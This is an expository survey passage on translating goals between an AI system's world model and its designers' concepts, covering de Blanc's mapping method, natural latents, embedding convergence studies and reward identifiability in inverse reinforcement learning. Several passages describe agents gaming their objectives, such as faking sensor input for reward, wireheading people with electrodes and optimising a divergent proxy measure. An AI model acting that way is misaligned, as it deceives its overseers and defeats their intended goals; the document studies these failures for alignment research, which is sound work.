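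Arbital recommends that the agent ask its programmers about such ambiguities instead of optimising a mixture, especially when the possible matches call for different strategies. The answer may be a value judgement that facts can't settle. For example, carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so an agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 diamond counts as diamond. Arbital compares this to the question of how much people should care about chimpanzees. Someone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and cognitive abilities has implicitly answered that question.

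The agent can ask its programmers which reading they meant only if it can find them in the new model, and asking becomes impractical if the new model splits thousands of concepts at once. Averaging the readings is a reasonable default when they differ little in value. In the corridor example, however, one reading is worth 1 where the other is worth 0, and the agent could find out which was meant by asking a single question.

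### What keeps the map the right way round

De Blanc holds the agent's sensors and actions fixed, treating them as properties of its body. "Left" is therefore the same action in both models, and "I see the right end" is the same observation. If these weren't fixed, the left end in one model could be matched to the right end in the other.

Suppose that both ends looked alike, so the agent could see only whether it was at an end, and that the procedure could pair the old model's "left" with the new model's "right". Let R be the operation that reverses the order of the four old locations, and replace φ with Rφ and ψ with ψR. Reversing the old corridor and swapping its two actions gives back the same corridor, so RT₀ᴿR = T₀ᴸ, where the superscripts stand for moves right and left. The simulation of the new model's "left" is then (ψR)T₀ᴿ(Rφ) = ψT₀ᴸφ, the same as before. The other terms are unchanged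 in the same way, so the reversed map has the same total mismatch as the original.

The reversed map translates new 1 to old 4, so a utility of 1 at the right end becomes a utility of 1 at the left end, and the agent walks the wrong way. Further optimisation would not reveal the mistake, because the two maps fit equally well.

Either anchor alone would prevent this. If the ends look different, the reversed map predicts the wrong observation at each end. If "right" must map to "right", the reversed map predicts that an agent at the left end that moves right will stay put.

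Two models held by one agent automatically share the same observations and motor actions, which can anchor a map between them. A person and an AI system often don't share these anchors. For example, a drone operator who cannot read LiDAR points has access to the drone's data but cannot use it as observations, and does not directly control the drone's motors. A map between their models needs some other anchor, such as words that both use for the same things, or examples that people have labelled.

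De Blanc's procedure matches the models by structure alone. The quantity it minimises does not include U, so the map is the same for every goal and the designers' wishes cannot distort it. But the procedure also gives distinctions nobody cares about as much weight as those that matter. In the SmartVault, confusing two positions inside the vault could be penalised as heavily as confusing the vault with a robber's pack.

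Each column of φ must also add up to 1, so every new state has to map to something in the old model. If the corridor turned out to have a door leading to a garden, φ would still map the garden to some mixture of the four old locations. The procedure has no way to mark a new state as unlike anything in the old model.

De Blanc restricts his method to finite models partly for convenience, and he leaves extensions such as continuous models and time steps of different lengths to others. Size is a harder obstacle, because a model with only 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million states, and φ between two such models would have about a trillion entries. De Blanc admits that his method is ad hoc and intractable for large models. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes the method as preliminary and the problem as open.

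### Defining the goal over observations

Defining utility over the agent's possible observations avoids the crisis, because these stay the same when its model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, does this by maximising a reward that arrives as part of its input. De Blanc rejects the approach because designers care about changes in the world, and the reward is only a proxy for those changes.

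An agent can satisfy such a goal by faking its input, as with the photographs of the burned-down forest. Better sensors make the deception harder, but Soares argues that the agent pursues the real goal only if that is the easiest way to get the reward. He cites Bird and Layzell (2002), who used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. The search found a design that used the circuit board's tracks as a radio and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers.

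A commenter on Arbital's article defended a less direct use of perception. The commenter argued that nobody would seriously try to write "diamond" or "programmer" into a model by hand, and that a system that had learned from its perceptions what a programmer is could use the same mechanism to find programmers after its model of physics changed. If so, the crisis would be largely an artefact of the diamond example.

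This is a good objection to hand-written goals, but learning from examples does not remove the ambiguity. If all the examples of "the second location" come from a corridor that the agent takes to have four locations, they fit "one step from the left end" and "two steps from the right end" equally well. The learned concept will pick out some location in the five-location corridor, but the designers won't have chosen which one.

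### Utility over a model the agent has yet to learn

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes calculating utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the states of that model. Designers can write the utility function directly if they know the environment completely, as in chess, but cannot write one if they know nothing about it. For the physical world, which falls between these cases, they write a specification, such as a description and photographs of a person, and the agent matches it to some structure in whatever model it learns.

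Hibbard's main purpose is to stop agents from deceiving themselves. In one example, the environment has three on-off variables. The agent can observe two of them and can overwrite those observations with any values. It scores 1 if its guess matches "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise. The variables follow a regular cycle with a 1% chance of disruption at each step, so the agent can infer the hidden one from the other two. The agent leaves its observations alone because overwriting them would make it miss the disruptions, and its expected score would fall towards the 0.5 it could get by guessing blindly.

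Hibbard argues from two examples and offers no general proof. He also notes that an agent in a fully predictable environment loses the incentive to keep observing once it has learned an accurate model.

The specification has an advantage over de Blanc's map because the agent can match it again whenever its model changes, without comparing the new model to an old one. A specification can also fail visibly. Hibbard acknowledges that "the environment variable that is not observed" might match no variable or several. In the corridor, "the location one step from the left end" picks out location 2 in the new model without any averaging, but "the second of the four locations" matches nothing once there are five.

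But the designers have to know which property they care about, and they may not notice that they have to choose while two properties always coincide. Hibbard also leaves open how the agent should match a specification to a learned model, which is the same step as φ, and assumes that suitable algorithms are available. His proposal shows that goals can refer to the world instead of to observations if somebody supplies the translation.

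### Asking what the old concept was tracking

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* starts from the reasons for valuing something and recommends, as a default, that if X turns out to consist of Y, Y inherits the value of X. For example, people who want the world to be warm for its own sake might learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Under this default, they would accept that the moving particles are heat and go on preferring warm summers to cold winters, rather than conclude that nothing is really warm and stop caring.

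Arbital presents this as a claim about what people should do, and acknowledges that consistency alone cannot establish it, because an agent that has stopped caring about warmth is as consistent as one that values moving particles. The argument is meant for someone who hasn't settled the question and would find it odd to end up valuing nothing.

The default is harder to apply when one concept turns out to have covered several things. People who valued the "heat" of both chilli peppers and fires would discover that the two have little in common physically. They might keep valuing both, or the discovery might change how they feel about one of them.

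An old theory can also be mistaken in a way that makes the closest match in the new theory the wrong one. Suppose people believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that this fluid was what they valued. When they learned that it did not exist, they could look for whatever most resembled it, perhaps electricity. Arbital suggests instead going back to the feeling of warmth that the caloric theory was meant to explain, and finding out what causes it.

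De Blanc's procedure can only look for the closest match, because it has the two models but not the reasons behind U. If the designers had wanted the agent at the second location because a charger stood there, a rescue would put the utility wherever the charger is in the five-location corridor. This gives a better answer than 0.503, but it requires information that neither model contains. The rescue also isn't an algorithm, and Arbital's article on diamonds says that nobody has even a candidate formula for it.

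### Poorer and richer models

The system's model can be poorer or richer than the one in which people define their utility. *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* argues that discussions of alignment routinely confuse the translation problems that arise in these two cases. It uses "mesatranslation" for translation to or from a model poorer than a human's, and "metatranslation" for translation between a human model and a superhuman one. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, likewise divides the problem into several that need different methods. One such problem is a change in how finely a model divides the world.

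The corridor example shows how the two problems differ. Suppose the designers know that there are five locations and value the middle one, but the agent's model has only four. The translation now uses ψ, which gives old 2 a score of 0.270 and old 3 a score of 0.283. The agent slightly prefers old 3 for no good reason, and it cannot represent the location its designers value. Learning about the fifth location fixes this, because the designers' score then applies directly.

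When the agent's model is more detailed than the designers' model, the problem grows as the agent learns more. Each refinement can add states like the middle location, or substances like carbon-14, that the designers' utility function doesn't cover. Soares expects the correspondence between atoms and a quantum model to be convoluted and full of such edge cases, if the quantum model has a counterpart for atoms at all.

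This supports the claim in *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* that progress in AI capabilities will solve most problems with poorer models and that richer models are the harder case. Many standard examples of misalignment involve poorer models. For instance, a system told to make people happy puts electrodes in their brains because its representation of happiness is too simple. The post's attempts to specify a diamond maximiser show that even these problems take some work to solve. A learned concept of diamond based on similarity might include whatever lookalike was easiest to produce, because it would not represent diamonds as made of carbon. A commenter replied that a representation learned from examples might well capture what things are made of, depending on the training data.

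The post also says that the models of its time strictly lagged behind people in how they represent the world, which one commenter doubted. "Strictly" is too strong, because the LiDAR drone already has a richer model of its surroundings than its operator does, though it may have no concept of what the operator is looking for. One system can therefore need both kinds of translation at once.

For the superhuman case, the post compares people to rats, whose brains encode objects but probably contain nothing like a human picture of the world, and challenges readers to translate between the rat's model and the human one. The comparison overstates the difficulty in one respect, because people can work out what a rat would count as food or danger without sharing its model. A richer model can therefore sometimes represent what matters to an animal with a poorer one, although the rat cannot check whether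 people got it right.

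## When a human concept is guaranteed to translate

Two models can make exactly the same predictions with different internal variables. This problem is known as indeterminacy, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made it famous. So even if a system predicts well, its model may not contain a counterpart to a particular human concept.

Suppose one model of a coin has a variable for the coin's bias, and initially treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A rival model replaces this variable with an urn that starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". Each flip is a random draw from the urn, after which the ball goes back in along with another of the same kind. After 7 heads in 10 flips, both models give the next flip an 8/12 chance of heads. Their predictions also match after every other possible sequence of flips, so no experiment with the coin could favour one model over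 the other.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which concepts translate despite this. De Blanc's φ was the closest available match between two whole models, whereas Wentworth and Lorell look for single variables that are certain to have a counterpart. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to some observations but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI system, this function is the part of φ that covers her concept.

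### Mediation and redundancy

One of their examples is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed molecular states of two large chunks of the gas, some distance apart. X₁ and X₂ are correlated, because fast molecules in one chunk suggest that the container is hot and the molecules in the other chunk are fast too. But once you know the temperature, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.

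A latent variable Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Λ is redundant if each part alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Temperature nearly meets both conditions, so it is an approximate natural latent. Whether the gas is above 20°C is redundant but doesn't mediate, since the exact temperature still links the chunks. The complete state of the left chunk mediates, but it isn't redundant because the right chunk doesn't determine it.

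Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that a mediating latent variable determines every redundant latent variable. Suppose Bob's variables mediate between the chunks but leave open whether the temperature is 20°C or 30°C. Since the chunks are independent given Bob's variables, a thermometer on the left would sometimes read 20°C while one on the right read 30°C. This can't happen, because the temperature is redundant and so the two readings always match. The temperature must therefore be a function of Bob's variables.

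Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because once he knows X₁, he can learn nothing more about the right chunk from the left. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ as well. A variable that is a function of each part is redundant. Suppose Alice's concept combined the temperature with the position of a speck of dust in the left chunk. Her concept would still mediate, but if Bob used X₂, his variable would contain no information about the speck's position.

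Alice's concept needs to be natural only if the guarantee has to cover every possible Bob. A particular system might well keep track of the speck, and then her concept would translate without being natural.

### What an approximate guarantee is worth

Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell extend the theorem to approximate ones. They measure error by how much entropy, or uncertainty, remains about one variable when another is known. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy.

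In the worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is whichever side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first median is only approximately redundant, because the second batch usually, but not always, has the same median. On average, someone who knows the second batch still has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. The theorem's bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, so someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. A more careful calculation halves this bound.

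This translates a system's variable, the bias, into Carol's concept of "mostly heads". For a question with two answers, 0.12 bits of uncertainty means that the best guess is wrong at most 6% of the time, and here it is wrong about 1.3% of the time. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of a half. The translation is virtually perfect for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, but little better than a guess for an almost fair coin. A small average error therefore doesn't show that a translation is reliable in any particular case.

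The theorem also connects the bias to the urn. The urn's contents after the first batch mediate between the batches, and counting the balls reveals which side came up more often. Someone who attributes the flips to a bias and someone who attributes them to an urn can therefore both understand "mostly heads".

### What the theorem assumes

Alice and Bob have to assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else. This is a demanding assumption for AI systems, which are useful partly because they predict some things better than people do.

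Part of the result still holds when Bob predicts better. The thermometer argument relied on the chunks being independent given Bob's variables and on the two readings matching, not on Alice's probabilities. Whether it still applies depends on whether her two ways of measuring her concept agree under Bob's better model.

Suppose Bob knows about currents in the gas that link the chunks in ways temperature doesn't explain. Alice's concept no longer mediates between the chunks, but if the readings still match, Bob's variables still determine it, so it carries over even though her picture is incomplete. Now suppose Bob knows about a heater beside the left chunk that occasionally switches on. The readings then sometimes differ, and in those cases "the temperature of the gas" has no single value. The second location in the corridor failed in the same way, when two descriptions that had always picked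 out one place picked out different places.

Wentworth and Lorell also apply the theorem to scientific change. A concept from an old theory is guaranteed to carry over to a new one if it is a natural latent over two parts of the world that the old theory predicted correctly, and if the new theory's variables explain all the interaction between those parts.

Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same parts. The parts can be any two sets of observations, but the choice affects which concepts are natural. One coin flip gives little information about the bias, so the bias isn't redundant over individual flips. Two batches of 500 flips give similar estimates of the bias, so a rounded value of it is approximately natural over the batches. The drone operator who can't interpret LiDAR points may share no usable X₁ with the drone.

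Finally, Bob's latent variables have to explain all the interaction between the parts. If Bob predicted the right chunk partly from a direct correlation with the left chunk that he had never explained, information about the temperature could bypass his latent variables. For the same reason, a researcher who examines a single layer of a neural network may miss a concept if other connections carry the information around that layer.

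Even when every assumption holds, the theorem shows only that a function exists. If Bob's latent variable is X₁, the function calculates Alice's temperature from the speeds of the molecules in the ordinary way, and Bob may have no variable for temperature. If someone scrambled Bob's variables with a secret code, a function would still exist, but it would include breaking the code. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

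There is reason to expect that efficient systems will represent natural latents explicitly. Any other mediator contains at least as much information, so a system that can pass only limited information between parts of its model should tend to pass the natural latent. This is plausible for a system under pressure to compress, but it is an intuition about what training favours and not part of the theorem.

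### Fairness and consent

Many physical concepts are good candidates for natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a process in which one property persists while everything else gets scrambled. That property is an approximate natural latent between the earlier and later states. In a sealed vault, the positions of the air molecules are soon scrambled, but the diamond remains. If the diamond were stolen between the two times, its presence would not persist, so the owner would need a different pair of observations to cover theft, the case that worries her most.

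Consent is a harder case. The two parts might be what a patient says to her surgeon before an operation and how she describes the decision a month later. For consent to be redundant, each part alone must be enough to determine whether she consented. Each usually is, but a patient who agreed out of fear may have used the same words as a willing one, and a patient whose operation went badly may misremember what she agreed to. Consent also doesn't fully mediate between the two parts, because her temperament and way of talking affect both conversations. Adding these traits to the latent variable would explain more of the correlation, but the variable would no longer be consent.

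For fairness, the parts might be two people's opinions about how to divide an inheritance. When nearly everyone agrees, either opinion is enough to infer the common verdict. When people disagree about whether the daughter who nursed her father should get more, there may be no common verdict to infer, and a system would most need guidance in such cases. Using opinions as the parts also makes the latent variable what people judge to be fair. If a whole society can be wrong about fairness, as many have been about slavery, the concept that translates is not quite the one people want.

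It may be possible to find better parts. A system that has learned from human writing may also represent consent well even if consent isn't a natural latent, but finding out whether it does requires studying that system.

### Whether networks converge

Wentworth and Lorell think convergence on shared concepts is common in practice. They point out that babies can learn a word from a few examples, which suggests that the babies have already singled out the things it might refer to. Researchers have tested for convergence in neural networks by comparing embeddings, the vectors networks use to represent inputs. A network gives nearby vectors to inputs it treats as similar.

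In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. For each of 1,024 captioned images, they compared the image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. The two lists overlapped more when the language model was more capable.

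Some measures of similarity rise with network size even when the representations being compared are unrelated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes. Longer vectors produce larger chance similarities, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To estimate the effect of chance, they shuffled which caption went with which image and recalculated the scores. After this correction, the correlation between language ability and centred kernel alignment, a standard measure of overall geometry, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between language ability and a measure of shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

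Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that vision and language models agree only roughly even on which items are nearest neighbours. The overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 13.5% in a collection of 1,024 items to 0.8% in one of 15 million. The overlap between models that worked with the same kind of data remained stable. In a small collection, a photograph of a car may have only a few other cars as possible neighbours. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. Koepke and colleagues infer that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

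Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute parts of both critiques. An item's ten nearest neighbours lie much closer to it in a collection of 15 million than in one of 1,024, so the larger collection makes the test stricter. They attribute at least part of the drop to this. They also argue that correcting the best score across all layers can remove a trend in overall geometry. For one family of language models, the correction changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its sign. They regard global convergence as an open question.

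The stricter test is the relevant one for translation. An owner who wants a diamond and not a glass replica needs the system to share her distinction between two objects that are alike in most respects. If they agree only on broad categories, the system's closest concept might be "shiny stone in the vault", which covers both.

The pattern is roughly what we would expect if networks share natural latents. If X₁ is a photograph and X₂ is its caption, either is enough to tell that there is a car, but the pose may appear only in the photograph and the make only in the caption. However, Koepke and colleagues found that richer captions did not produce fine-grained agreement, so missing information in the captions can't be the whole explanation. Convergence also varies between inputs. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measures how closely vision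 models agree on each image, and uses that agreement to select images that raise or lower the alignment between vision and language.

Translating between networks is a more direct test than comparing neighbours. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, which translates text embeddings from one model to another. It learned from a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by the other. Training rewarded it for producing output that resembled the target model's embeddings, for recovering the original embedding after translating it there and back, and for preserving the similarities between passages.

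A translation counted as successful if it was closer to the correct embedding than to any other in a batch of 8,192 new passages. In 18 of the 20 translation directions between five text models, more than 90% of passages were translated successfully. The translator was less reliable on unfamiliar material. On medical records, the success rate ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the pair of models. In translations to or from CLIP, which had also learned from images, it ranged from 0% to 72%.

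When Jha and colleagues stopped requiring the translator to preserve similarities between embeddings, success for one pair of models fell from 91% to 0%, and the correct embedding ranked no higher than chance. The translator still had to recover the original embedding after a round trip. Dropping that requirement instead was about as damaging.

This is good evidence that shared structure can sometimes be enough to find a translation as well as to guarantee that one exists. But Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to networks with the same training objective and the same kind of data, and a person and an AI system generally share neither. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) similarly uses rotations to translate between embeddings of brain scans from different people who were not shown the same images. It reports a shared space, but human brains are much more alike than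 a brain and a language model are.

### Translating when one party lacks a concept

When a concept has no exact counterpart in another language, it may still be possible to say what it implies and what would imply it. *Do You Know What I Mean?* (Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin, 2026) defines two such translations of a statement. The inner, or lower, translation is the most general statement in the other language that guarantees the original. The outer, or upper, translation is the most specific statement in that language that the original guarantees.

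In their example, one agent describes oil prices in steps of $10 and another in steps of ¥100, where ¥100 is worth exactly $15. The second agent also knows that prices can be negative, as they briefly were during the Covid pandemic, while the first has never considered this. Here, the first agent represents a person and the second an AI system.

| System's statement | Value in dollars | Inner translation | Outer translation |
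|---|---|---|---|
| Between ¥400 and ¥600 | $60 to $90 | $60 to $90 | $60 to $90 |
| Between ¥500 and ¥700 | $75 to $105 | $80 to $100 | $70 to $110 |
| Below ¥200 | Below $30, possibly negative | Below $30, with negative prices excluded | Undefined |

When the two translations coincide, the statement belongs to a common language that is unambiguous to both parties. Here that language describes prices in steps of $30. When the translations differ, the person gets a range of probabilities. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that the price is between $80 and $100 and a 60% chance that it is between $70 and $110, then "between ¥500 and ¥700" has a probability between 40% and 60%.

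A range of utilities avoids the arbitrary 0.503 that de Blanc's map gave the middle of the corridor. If the middle overlaps old locations 2 and 3 without containing either, its outer translation is "location 2 or location 3", and no old location guarantees being in the middle. Its utility is then somewhere between 0 and 1, so the agent can tell that it needs to ask. Leaving a translation undefined is similarly useful because it would mark the garden beyond the corridor as outside the old model, which de Blanc's map could not do.

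Differences in awareness are easy to miss when a statement contains "not". Suppose the vault's owner asks for any outcome in which the diamond is not stolen, thinking only that it might be safe or scratched. The system knows that a laser could also vaporise it. A literal translation of "not stolen" would include the vaporised diamond. Guerdjikova and colleagues' rule for negation excludes it, because the inner translation of "not stolen" covers only possibilities the owner is aware of.

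A translation can be inexact even when translating back recovers the original word. Suppose a person divides prices into low and high, while the system divides them into low, middling and high, and the person's boundary falls within the system's middling range. The inner translation of the person's "high" is the system's "high", and the outer translation back is the person's "high" again, even though the first step dropped the middling prices above the person's boundary. Using the outer translation both ways reveals the mismatch, because "high" becomes "middling or high" and comes back as "low or high".

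Guerdjikova and colleagues prove that, for languages rich enough to combine any set of statements, translations that satisfy their conditions exist exactly when both languages describe parts of a single space of possibilities. Using these translations requires knowing which statements in one language imply which statements in the other. In the oil example, the exchange rate provides this knowledge, but a person and an AI system would first have to find an equivalent.

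## What choices reveal about an objective

Suppose the vault's owner and the system share the same concepts, so both can tell a safe diamond from a stolen one. How each ranks these outcomes is still hidden and usually has to be inferred from their choices. Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers an objective from such behaviour. Several objectives often explain the same behaviour equally well, and observing more behaviour doesn't always help to tell them apart.

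The objective in this work is usually a reward function R(s, a, s′), a score for taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. The agent maximises its total reward, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

### Changes that leave choices the same

Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it changes no choices, so choices can show how one difference in value compares with another, but not how much the owner values the diamond in absolute terms. When rewards arrive step by step, adding a constant to each reward also leaves choices unchanged if the process never ends, but if it can end, an extra point per step gives the agent a reason to prolong it.

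Potential shaping pays the agent for entering certain states and charges it for leaving them. It gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replaces R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole history the added terms cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't affect. Suppose a robot in a hall can put the diamond in a small safe there for a reward of 6, or carry it up the stairs to the vault, which takes two time steps, for a reward of 10 on arrival. γ is 0.9, and the potential is 5 on the stairs and 0 everywhere else.

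| | Plain rewards | Shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to stairs | 0 | 4.5 |
| Stairs to vault | 10 | 5 |
| Total for the vault if γ = 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total for the vault if γ = 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| Total for the safe | 6 | 6 |

The robot gains nothing by going to the stairs and turning back, although the shaped rewards might suggest that it values being there. The penalty for returning is 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5, and this cancels the reward for reaching the stairs. With either set of rewards, the robot heads for the vault. If it discounted future rewards more heavily, with γ at 0.5, it would use the safe under the plain rewards but still go to the vault under the shaped ones.

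Reward can also move between the possible outcomes of a single action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) calls this S′-redistribution. Suppose an action leads to x or y with equal chance. Objective A scores them 1 and 1, and objective B scores them 2 and 0. A safe alternative is worth 1.5 under both objectives. The action averages 1 under both, so an agent with either objective chooses the alternative. If x becomes 90% likely, the action is still worth 1 under A but 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 under B, so an agent with objective B now chooses the action.

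A system can therefore agree with its users on every choice in one environment even though its objective differs from theirs. The agreement carries over to another environment only if something besides those choices rules out objectives like B. S′-redistribution also permits any change to the reward for outcomes that can't happen. If nobody could break into the vault during testing, the system's behaviour in the tests is compatible with any reward for a theft.

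### What each model of behaviour determines

To infer an objective from choices, an observer needs a model of how objectives produce choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows exactly what an observer who knows the whole policy can infer about the objective under each of the three most common models.

| Assumed behaviour | What stays undetermined | What the observer can recover |
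|---|---|---|
| Optimal: the agent takes all the best actions and no others | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state | The best policies, but usually not how the others rank |
| Boltzmann-rational: the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its value) | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Maximum causal entropy: the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |

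A perfect agent's choices reveal only the order in which it ranks its options, but an agent who makes mistakes also reveals how much the options differ in value, because it errs less often when the gap is larger. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational owner errs once in a hundred choices between a safe diamond and a scratched one, but once in ten between a scratched diamond and a badly scratched one. The gap in value is then about twice as large in the first pair.

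The same holds when people pick the better of two pieces of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons of short fragments can determine the reward for every possible step exactly, while noiseless comparisons leave its scale, and sometimes much more, undetermined. An observer with only noiseless comparisons may not know whether the owner would accept a gamble to avoid a scratch. But the extra information from noisy comparisons depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form and on unlimited data.

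Real people fit none of these models, so Skalse and Abate also ask how wrong a model can be before the inference fails. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will still identify the best policies correctly if, in every state, the person takes the best action more often than any other. Someone who would rather not eat the biscuits on her desk, but eats them most afternoons, breaks this condition, and the observer will conclude that she prefers eating them. To recover the full ranking, the observer can be wrong only about β. The optimality model tolerates no errors, and all three models fail if the observer has the wrong discount or the wrong probabilities for the outcomes of actions.

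### How far apart two objectives are

An observer who can't identify an objective exactly may still want to know whether a guess is close. Comparing the guess's scores directly with the objective's is misleading. Doubling all of an objective's scores can change them by a large amount without changing any choice. If the scores are tiny, reversing their signs barely changes them but reverses every preference.

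STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of distances that avoids this. A STARC distance first removes potential shaping and S′-redistribution from each reward function, for example by replacing R(s, a, s′) with how much better it is to take action a in state s than to follow some fixed policy. It then rescales both functions to the same size and measures the distance between the results. In Skalse and Abate's standard version, 0 means that the objectives rank all policies the same way and 1 means that they rank them in reverse order. The distance is small if and only if the worst-case loss from optimising one objective in place of the other is small relative to the gap in value between the best and worst policies.

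In the example with x and y, the STARC distance between A and B is 0 when the odds are even. When x is 90% likely, the distance is 1 because A and B then rank the only two options in opposite orders. The distance changes because STARC is defined for one set of transition probabilities and one discount, and ignores differences between objectives that have no effect under those settings.

EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2021, does not use the environment's transition probabilities. Rescaling and potential shaping do not change the EPIC distance, but S′-redistribution can, so EPIC can distinguish A from B even when the odds are equal. This is useful if the system may later be used in a different environment, but the distance can also be large between objectives that lead to identical choices in the current one. Skalse and Abate note that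 EPIC and STARC both give an upper bound on the loss, but only STARC also gives a lower bound.

Both measures compare two reward functions over the same states, so comparing V with U requires first translating U into U∘φ. A distance of zero between V and U∘φ is no evidence that φ is correct.

Skalse and Abate use STARC to show how far apart two objectives can be in a new environment, even if they explained behaviour equally well in the old one. If a behaviour model predicts the same behaviour for rewards that differ only by S′-redistribution, even a slight change in the transition probabilities can put two such objectives at distance 1. A change in the discount can do the same for any model that predicts the same behaviour for rewards that differ only by potential shaping, unless actions don't affect what happens next.

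Such a small change is enough because the scores can be extreme. An objective that scores x at 101 and y at −99 also averages 1 at even odds. If x becomes 51% likely, the average rises to 3, twice the value of the safe alternative. An observer who knew that all scores lay between 0 and 2 would know that a change of one percentage point altered the action's value by at most 0.02. That limit would come from the assumption about scores, not from anything the agent did.

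A better remedy is to watch the agent in more than one environment. Suppose we infer from how often it chooses an action that the action is worth 1 when x and y are equally likely, and 1.8 when x is 90% likely. Then x must be worth 2 and y must be worth 0. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar ambiguities, and suggest that data from several environments could reduce them.

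### Predicting a system from its past behaviour

So far the observer has known how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. A system may have its own beliefs about this, which affect what it does in a new situation. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict without access to those beliefs. They assume that the system maximises expected utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where people have watched it.

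In their example, a medical system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. The score is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. In the training data, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. All of these patients recover with treatment 1, and half recover with treatment 0. Doctors then want to use the system for patients who also take a drug that gives everybody healthy blood pressure.

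Nothing changes for the 40% whose blood pressure was already healthy, so they contribute 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to treatment 1's average advantage. But the data don't show how the other 60% would respond with healthy blood pressure. The system might expect treatment 1 to cure all of them and treatment 0 none, or the reverse. The advantage it expects from treatment 1 is therefore between 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Because this range includes both negative and positive values, the observer can't predict which treatment the system will choose, even knowing exactly what it is trying to maximise.

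The bounds narrow when the new situation resembles the old one. If 80% of patients had started with healthy blood pressure and responded the same way, the bounds would be 0.2 and 0.6, and the observer could predict treatment 1. If the system learned that something about blood pressure would be different, but not what, the observer couldn't rule anything out.

The system may also have learned an objective that differs from the recorded outcome. In the medical example, the record contains a biological marker of health, Y, but the system maximises its own measure, Y*. Bellot and colleagues assume that whenever Y indicates health, Y* also does with probability at least α. If α is 0.9, at least 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 of patients count as healthy by Y* after treatment 1. After treatment 0, that share could be as high as 1, so treatment 1's advantage could be as low as 0.36 − 1 = −0.64. By the same reasoning,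 it could be as high as 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82.

With no assumption linking Y and Y*, α is 0 and the range becomes −1 to 1. Every outcome scores between 0 and 1, so that range would hold for any pair of treatments and any data. The observer's thorough measurements of Y therefore don't narrow the range, because the system chooses by Y*.

Setting α to 1 doesn't restore the original bounds either. The range is then −0.6 to 0.8, because the assumption concerns only patients recorded as healthy. Some of the others might also count as healthy under the system's measure, just as a system guarding a diamond might score a glass replica as highly as the real thing. Anyone relying on a correlation between V and U therefore has to check it in both directions.

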